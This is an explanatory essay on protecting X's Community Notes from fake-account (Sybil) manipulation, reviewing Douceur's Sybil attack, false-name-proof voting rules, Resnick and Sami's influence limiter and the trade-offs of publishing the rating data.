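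The extra axis could also make scores less reliable even when raters are honest. Selvam and colleagues warn that it might represent writing style, tone or humor instead of a meaningful political divide. A note could then score well because it appeals both to people who like jokes and to people who don't. Goyal and colleagues add that most contributors rate fewer than 1% of notes, which leaves little data for estimating the additional numbers the axis requires.

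Their own tests show benefits as well as costs. Adding a second axis to the current model reduced its squared error on held-out ratings from 0.082 to 0.071, while adding QS-MF to the one-axis model reduced it only to 0.079. Yet early estimates of note quality became less accurate:

| Ratings available for a note | Error with one axis | Error with two axes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
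| 40 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 160 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Each model's target was again its own later scores, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable. Still, the second axis did worst on notes with few ratings, and the median note on X has only 26. A platform could use one axis for a note's early score and add a second as a check once many people have rated it, but by then the note may already have been public for hours.

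## How far can any defence based on ratings alone go?

A good statistical test can catch a careless attacker, but not one whose accounts have rated just as honest users with varied views would, because nothing in their ratings distinguishes those accounts until they rate the target.

Suppose ten sincere contributors, five from each side of the viewpoint axis, approve an accurate note. In a second case, one person approves a false note using ten accounts whose past ratings match those of the sincere contributors one for one. The two tables of ratings are identical, so a program whose only input is the table has to give both notes the same score and can't show the accurate one while hiding the false one.

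Knowing how common attacks are doesn't help to identify the faked notes either. Suppose one in fifty notes with this kind of support owes it to an attack. Real and faked support produce the same table of ratings, so after examining the table, the probability that a given note's support is faked is still one in fifty. An operator who hides all such notes hides 49 good ones for every bad one.

Real attackers do not imitate genuine users perfectly, so a detector can look for the habits that reveal them. But an attacker who learns of the detector can correct those habits, and the argument concerns the point at which none remain. The argument also weakens each time the attacker reuses the same accounts.

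### Dropping an assumption

The argument needs several assumptions, and a defense can escape it by making one of them false:

| Assumption | Defense that drops it | What the defense then relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The program sees only ratings | Checks on timing, devices or social ties | Attackers failing to fake those as well |
| Accounts cost almost nothing | Phone checks, minimum age, proof of identity | The attacker's budget being smaller than the bill |
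| Accounts choose what to rate | Random assignment of raters | False accounts being a small share of the pool |
| Nothing outside the ratings shows an item's quality | Expert checks, or the user's own later experience | Somebody trustworthy supplying the answer |

Random assignment works without the need to identify false accounts. If an attacker controlled 1,000 of X's 1.15 million rater accounts and X drew 20 at random, the chance of drawing at least one false account would be under 2%.

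An attacker with ten million accounts, however, would make up most of any sample, so random assignment also needs a way to limit how many accounts one party can hold.

### Douceur's Sybil attack

The problem of one party posing as many takes its name from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which studied peer-to-peer systems, where computers rely on strangers' machines. Such a system might store a file on several machines so that no single bad one can destroy it. But if one machine can pose as several, all the copies may end up on that machine.

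Without a trusted authority, a computer can test newcomers itself or accept those whom others vouch for. Douceur proved that both methods fail in most realistic conditions:

- Suppose the test uses up a resource, such as computing power spent on a puzzle. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as ρ participants.
- If the tests don't all happen at the same time, the attacker can take them one after another with the same machine, and there is no limit on the number of false identities.
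- If q accepted participants can vouch for a newcomer, q attackers can vouch for as many false newcomers as they like.
- If honest participants don't coordinate when they test, even the weakest attacker can present about one identity for every q honest participants. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, that makes 100 identities.

The condition about timing matters most for a rating site, where people sign up over many years. An attacker can solve one CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups) today and a second tomorrow, and keep both accounts. *Distributed Computing Column 43* (2011) noted that solving 1,000 CAPTCHAs cost only a few dollars and concluded that such tests deter only casual attackers. A recurring charge, such as the monthly fee for a phone number, works better because the attacker has to pay for all the accounts at once. Douceur also considered a recurring test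 that requires participants to keep storing data the tester can ask for at any time, but honest participants would have to give up most of their storage to pass it.

A trusted authority that issues one identity per person would solve the problem. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one, and that in practice somebody has to check people by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. Many systems instead depend on an authority implicitly. Douceur's example was a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the body that allocates them. X's phone check similarly relies on phone companies, which don't promise to give each customer only one number.

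Social ties may also provide evidence, if false accounts struggle to make real friends. In *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure*, Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu object that earlier methods of this kind assume links to honest users are hard to get, and that they miss a simple class of attacks already seen online.

### Voting rules that make extra votes pointless

A designer can look for a rule under which nobody gains by using false identities, instead of trying to detect them. A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter does better by casting more than one vote, whatever the others do. Majority rule is not false-name-proof, since an extra vote can break a tie.

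Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, worked out the best false-name-proof rule for choosing between two alternatives, A and B. When extra votes are free, the best rule picks an alternative if it gets every vote and otherwise flips a coin, even if 100 people vote for A and only one votes for B.

The result improves a great deal if each extra vote has a cost c, on a scale where getting one's preferred outcome is worth 1. An extra vote is not worth buying if it raises the chance of winning by no more than c. A tie gives A a 50% chance, a lead of one vote can give it at most 50% plus c, a lead of two at most 50% plus 2c, and so on. The best rule uses all of this allowance. When both sides have at least one vote and A has at least as many as B,

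P(A wins) = min[1, ½ + c(x_A − x_B)]

where x_A and x_B are the numbers of votes. This is A's chance of winning with c = 0.01:

| Votes for A and B | Majority rule | Extra votes are free | Each extra vote costs 0.01 | Same cost, but groups can share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 55% |
| 60 and 40 | 100% | 50% | 70% | 50.4% |
| 600 and 400 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50.4% |

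To make cheating unprofitable, the rule picks the less popular alternative 30% of the time when the vote is 60 to 40, even if nobody has cheated. This happens less often in larger elections, because the lead that guarantees a win stays at 1/(2c), here 50 votes, while the typical margin grows. In *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, Wagman and Conitzer (2014) proved that if voters' preferences are independent random draws, the chance of picking the majority's choice approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. Even a small cost can therefore get around some of the older impossibility results, as they also argue.

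The lead the rule requires depends on c, the cost of an account relative to what the outcome is worth to the attacker. At $3 an account, an outcome worth $300 makes c 0.01, and the rule requires a lead of 50. If the outcome is worth $30,000, the rule requires a lead of 5,000, and few notes on X get that many ratings.

The last column of the table is less encouraging. Suppose c is 0.15 and two people on each side have voted. If A's two supporters agree to buy one extra vote each, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%, so each of them gains 0.30 for a payment of 0.15. A rule that also discourages such agreements has to give each additional vote less effect as the number of supporters grows:

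P(A wins) = min[1, ½ + c/x_B + c/(x_B + 1) + … + c/(x_A − 1)]

In a large election, the outcome under this rule depends roughly on the ratio of the votes, so 600 against 400 is no more convincing than 60 against 40. Wagman and Conitzer showed that with c = 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of voters favoring A, the rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time as the electorate grows. A political campaign is more like such a group than a lone voter, because many people benefit when it succeeds.

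No platform would decide at random whether to show a correction. These rules are designed to exclude every profitable attack, but a platform can tolerate an occasional one. They also treat every vote alike, so a voter can't earn trust.

### Limiting influence to what a rater has earned

*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes a method that lets raters earn trust. The harm a rater can do depends on how much that rater has already improved the predictions for a particular user. The user's later ratings of the same items show whether the predictions got better or worse.

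In a simplified version, the recommender predicts the probability that Emma will like a film. Its error is the squared difference between that prediction and her eventual rating (1 for like, 0 for dislike). Every rater starts with a small credit.

1. When a rater rates a film, the recommender calculates what its prediction would become if it used the rating in full.
2. It moves only part of the way there. The fraction equals the rater's credit, up to a maximum of 1.
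3. After Emma has rated the film, the recommender calculates how much the full move would have reduced the error, multiplies that by the same fraction, and adds the result to the rater's credit. If the error would have grown, the credit falls.

Suppose an honest rater starts with a credit of 0.01, and the current prediction for Emma and a film is 0.5. With full influence, the rater's opinion would move the prediction to 0.9. Emma likes the film, so the full move would have cut the error from 0.25 to 0.01, and the rater's credit grows by 24%, to 0.0124. After 22 ratings this useful, the rater has full influence.

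An attacker uses a new account to promote a film that Emma will dislike, trying to raise the prediction from 0.5 to 1, but it rises only to 0.505. When Emma rates the film, the account's credit falls to 0.0025, so its next false rating will have even less effect.

An account can't lose more credit on a film than it has, so over its lifetime the harm it does can exceed the good by at most its starting credit. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami's summary of this work, sets that starting credit at c/n. An attacker with n false identities can then do at most c in net damage across all items. (Here c is a limit on damage, not the price of a vote.) They call such a system (n, c)-robust. The proof requires some mild technical conditions on the attack but no assumption about how many raters are honest.

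The order of ratings matters in the influence limiter, as the order of trades does in a prediction market, where traders profit by moving the price toward the right answer before others do. A rating that doesn't change the prediction earns the rater no trust, so attackers can't build trust by copying the published scores, as they could in the earlier reputation system.

But the limit applies to total damage, and an attacker may care about only one item. In the example, c is 1 and n is 100. If all 100 new accounts promote the same film, they can move Emma's prediction from 0.5 to 0.82 before they use up most of their credit. Setting c to 0.1 would limit the prediction to 0.55, but an honest newcomer would then need 33 useful ratings instead of 22 to gain full influence. A patient attacker can also earn credit by slightly improving many predictions, then use it all on one film. This might achieve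 the attacker's aim even though Emma would be no worse off in total.

### The information a robust system has to discard

The drawback of this protection is that the recommender mostly ignores honest newcomers' first ratings. In the example, with c at 1, guarding against 100 identities takes 22 useful ratings per rater, 10,000 identities takes 43, and a million takes 65. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows no faster than log(n/c).

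In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, Resnick and Sami (2008) then proved that a cleverer algorithm can't avoid the loss. In the worst case, any (n, c)-robust recommender has to discard information on the order of log(n/c) from each genuine rater.

The proof uses attackers who guess. Suppose 1,000 accounts predict by coin flip whether Emma will like each film. About one of them will get the first ten right by luck. A genuine newcomer who knows Emma's taste may have the same record, so a recommender can't give the newcomer much influence without giving it to the lucky guesser too. Among a million guessers, about one will get the first 20 right. Multiplying the number of accounts by 1,000 therefore adds about ten ratings to the record a newcomer needs to gain influence.

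If the number of false accounts is unlimited, no record is long enough. A recommender that resists unlimited identities must discard everything genuine raters tell it, which makes it useless. Resnick and Sami therefore reach the same requirement as Douceur, a limit on the number of identities, even though their recommender has evidence that his computers lack.

### When nobody learns the right answer

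The influence limiter depends on Emma saying whether she liked the film after she watches it, and an attacker can't change her answer. Community Notes has no equivalent, because nobody later reports whether a note was truly helpful. Goyal and colleagues add that assigning truth labels to political notes would draw criticism from one or both sides.

The system could use its own final verdict instead, but that would reverse the incentive in a successful attack. Suppose false accounts move the predicted helpfulness of a bad note from 0.3 to 0.7:

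| What serves as the right answer | Error before | Error after | Effect on the accounts' credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest outside judgment (0) | 0.09 | 0.49 | Falls |
| The system's own verdict, after the attack succeeds (1) | 0.49 | 0.09 | Rises |

With the system's verdict as the standard, one successful attack helps to pay for the next, and the guarantee is lost.

Goyal and colleagues relate their weighting method, QS-MF, to peer prediction, a family of methods that score each person's report against other people's when no right answer is available. Earlier theorists showed that such scoring can make honesty worthwhile, but if an attacker controls enough of the peers, a false report will match theirs and score well. QS-MF can reduce the influence of careless or one-sided raters, but it can't provide the influence limiter's guarantee.

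A random sample of contributors could replace Emma more safely. X already solicits ratings for population sampling, and it could give raters credit for predicting what the sample will say. The attacker would then have to corrupt the sample to corrupt the credits. The guarantee would be weaker than the original because it would protect the sample's opinion rather than the truth, and a small sample's opinion is noisy. Raters would also be able to earn credit only on notes X had sampled.

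To stop synthetic consensus, this adaptation would also have to account for a rating's delayed effects, because the influence limiter measures only the immediate change that a rating causes. In the two-phase attack, the early ratings barely change any note's score. They are meant to affect how the model interprets the account's later ratings. Resnick and Sami left delayed effects to future work, but warned that the danger is greater in recommenders than in markets, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can easily work out how a rating will affect later predictions.

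### Should the code and ratings be public?

X makes that calculation especially easy by publishing both its algorithm and its data. Selvam and colleagues estimate that converting every note into numbers for their forecasting model would cost at most $20, and that training the model takes only a few hours of computing. They think the cost may fall further as models improve.

If X kept the ratings secret, an attacker couldn't calculate which notes need the fewest false supporters or check where the model has placed each account. They would have to rely on a surrogate model built from whatever remained visible, and would probably waste accounts on notes they couldn't lift. Each failed attempt would also give X another chance to notice them.

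But secrecy wouldn't hide the basic method. Anyone who follows politics can guess which side will like many of the notes, and can have an account vote accordingly. This would put the account only roughly where the attacker wanted it, but the attack works despite small errors in position. Notes that pass are public, so the attacker could still see whether the attack had worked.

Secrecy would hurt defenders more. Selvam and colleagues credit X's openness with making their study possible, and X deployed countermeasures before they published it. Several of the researchers work for X, but outsiders also used the same public data to measure how often election notes fail and how many notes lose their status after display. Neither result was favorable to the company. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, had only summary figures. With a closed system, the public also has to trust that the operator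 isn't favoring one side.

The case for openness seems stronger, especially for the code and old ratings. Fresh ratings help an attacker most, so X could withhold a note's ratings until the note's status locks, rather than for 48 hours. Researchers could still study everything afterward, but journalists and other outsiders would lose the chance to spot a campaign in progress.

Random assignment avoids much of this conflict. X can publish exactly how it draws raters for a note, and even release the list after rating ends, without helping anyone predict the next draw.
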